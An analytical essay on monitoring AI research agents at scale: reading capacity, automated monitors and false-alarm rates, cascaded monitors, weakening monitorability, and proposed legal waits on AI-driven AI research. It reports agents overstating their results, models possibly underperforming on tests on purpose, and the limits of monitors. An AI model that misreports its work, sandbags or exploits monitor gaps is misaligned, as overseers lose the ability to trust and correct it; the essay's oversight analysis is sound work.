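Many automatic stops depend on reading what agents write, and people can't read fast enough. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents, each writing 1,000 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one), would produce almost a trillion tokens a day. A thousand full-time researchers could read about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of the total. The assumed writing speed may be too high, but even at a tenth of that speed, they could read only about one thousandth. If computing capacity keeps growing as it has since 2022, the share would fall from one ten-thousandth to about one millionth in four years.

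OpenAI has responded by extending its automated monitors to research, after using them mainly on agents that write code for its staff. The monitors check agents' written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage and similar behavior, and page staff about the most serious cases. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. Its new rule gives staff thirty minutes to show that an alert is false, so a day would have been more than enough time.

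That estimate deserves some caution because OpenAI made it after the event, when it knew what behavior to look for. A monitor's value also depends on how many false pages it sends. A page alone might not have helped, since a security tool had alerted staff two weeks before the breach and they let the evaluation continue. The new expectation that staff will pause when in doubt may matter more than the extra warning.

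False pages are a severe constraint at this scale. If 10,000 agents each take six actions a minute, they take 86 million a day. To keep false pages to ten a day, the monitors could wrongly page staff about only one action in 8.6 million. No single check is likely to be that accurate, so companies use several in a row. Lermen describes a Google DeepMind plan of this kind, in which cheap monitors pass uncertain cases to more capable ones.

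This arrangement also keeps down the computing cost. Suppose the first monitor is a tenth of the size of the agents' model and reads everything once, and a full-sized monitor reads the 1% of cases that it passes on. If the cost of reading a token is proportional to the size of the model, then

**monitoring cost = 0.10 + 0.01 × 1 = 11% of what the agents use.**

That is equivalent to running 1,100 more agents. The figure could be lower, because models read text more efficiently than they write it, or higher, if the monitor has to reread the whole history of a job to judge each new action. A company could avoid most of this extra computation by monitoring only a sample, as Anthropic did before July, but it would miss most rare events.

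Automated monitors may also become less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute tracks the properties of new models that let a monitor catch undesirable behavior. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The institute also says that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. A company should therefore retest its monitors on every new model, because a monitor that would have caught the agents of July 2026 may miss their successors.

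### Summaries and switched-off controls

People who can't read the agents' work will read summaries of it, and nobody can tell from a summary what it leaves out. At Lermen's ratio, a 500-word summary would stand for five million words. Agents also don't always summarize their own work honestly. Both of Owen and Bye's agents overstated their results. A separate monitor could write the summary, but it might omit the same things if it was built on a similar model. Whoever signs off a hold point should also read some of the original records, including a random sample and the cases the monitors were least sure about. The random sample would reveal common problems but probably miss rare ones.

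A harder problem is that people switch off controls that interrupt them too often. The drillers at Pryor Trust switched off alarms that only bothered them with noise. An automatic stop that halts a researcher's experiment twice a week gives the researcher a much stronger motive to bypass it. A company can reduce the temptation by making each stop narrow, so that one agent loses its access while the rest of the experiment continues, and by having someone available at night to lift mistaken stops. It can also require a second person to approve any bypass, set the bypass to expire within hours, and count how many are in force. If the count rises, the stops are probably too sensitive, and staff should fix them before people get used to working without them.

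Competition creates the same temptation for the whole company. *Bare Minimum Mitigations* warns that market pressure may lead AI companies to hand most of their software research to agents. A company that holds each new model for two weeks also gives its rivals two weeks to gain ground. Anthropic has accepted a longer delay, putting off the first stage of training its next model until at least January 2027 because of safety and security concerns, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling a six-week delay "very substantial" and reports that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work.

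Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and any competitive harm from a delay would show up later, if rivals used the time to get ahead. Amodei wants the law to impose similar limits on every leading company, which would remove much of that disadvantage.

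### A speed limit for AI research

Several recent proposals would turn the hold point into a legal limit on how fast AI can improve AI. Anthropic has started with a voluntary version. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and the wait could grow. Parekh notes that Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also calls for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, but rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

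AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests making companies wait much longer, at least nine months after a model finishes training, before using it for AI research. The top score on Epoch's index is currently rising 14 points a year, so such a model would be about 10 points behind the best one.

These compulsory waits would lengthen the delay τ in Burtsev's limit on how fast an extra gain can grow, ln(R)/τ, so the limit gives a rough idea of their effect. The table shows the gain's shortest possible doubling time if R is 1.5 and the whole wait is added to the existing delay.

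| Compulsory wait | Doubling time, 16-week delay | Doubling time, one-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 14 days | 31 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 60 days | 42 weeks | 22 weeks |
| 90 days | 49 weeks | 29 weeks |
| 9 months | 94 weeks | 74 weeks |

Anthropic's 14-day wait would make little difference with a sixteen-week delay. With a one-month delay, it would lengthen the doubling time by almost half, and the 60-day wait in the proposed law would triple it. AI Futures Project likewise says of its own proposal that a wait matters most if AI research is rapidly speeding itself up, so people who doubt this will happen have less reason to object. The table probably overstates the effect, because a company could do some of its usual testing during the wait. It also leaves out progress from people, older models and additional chips.

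Unlike a direct limit on capability, a wait can be enforced without measuring capability precisely. AI Futures Project also proposes a rule that does depend on measurement. Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their computing power on running models for outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. The government would adjust these shares according to a measure such as Epoch's index. But with weekly tests, that index takes about 11 weeks to show that the pace of progress has doubled, so the government would always be responding to the pace of a few months earlier. Companies might also make their models underperform on the tests, although AI Futures Project expects that auditors could detect this.

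Waits are also hard to enforce. Auditors would have to decide whether a given use of a model counts as AI research, which can look much like safety research or ordinary programming. AI Futures Project also concedes that fixed shares of computing power provide most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak, when it is least useful.

AI Futures Project would prefer a rule that limits risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, for example 1% a month. AI Futures Project calls this enormously high compared with aviation, where regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. If three companies each ran that 1% risk every month, the combined chance of a catastrophe would reach about 40% in 17 months. AI Futures Project still considers this an improvement,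 because in its example the risk without any limit is 75%. But nobody knows how to measure such probabilities, and companies would press the assessors for low estimates.

Critics also say the general idea is too vague. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what "pacing" AI would involve, which leaves opponents free to attack things its supporters don't want. Leicht thinks governments will probably try to slow AI eventually anyway, and may adopt a flawed method if nobody has worked out a better one. The 14-day wait is specific enough that critics can respond to what it actually proposes.

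The most common objection is that an American limit would let China catch up. AI Futures Project replies that Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using American methods, so slower American progress would slow them too. It puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. American companies also can't yet protect their models from theft by a government, so racing ahead might give China a better model to steal.

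These arguments are plausible, but the one-year figure is an estimate, and a government would want to keep checking it because so much depends on it. If each 90-day wait delayed American progress by the full 90 days, four waits would use up the year. In practice the loss would be smaller, because research would continue with older models during each wait.

An international limit would avoid this problem but would be harder to verify. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, responded with 23 recommendations, including that the US use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify that both sides follow them. This would help the two countries agree on a slowdown more quickly if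 both later wanted one, but would not commit either to slowing down.
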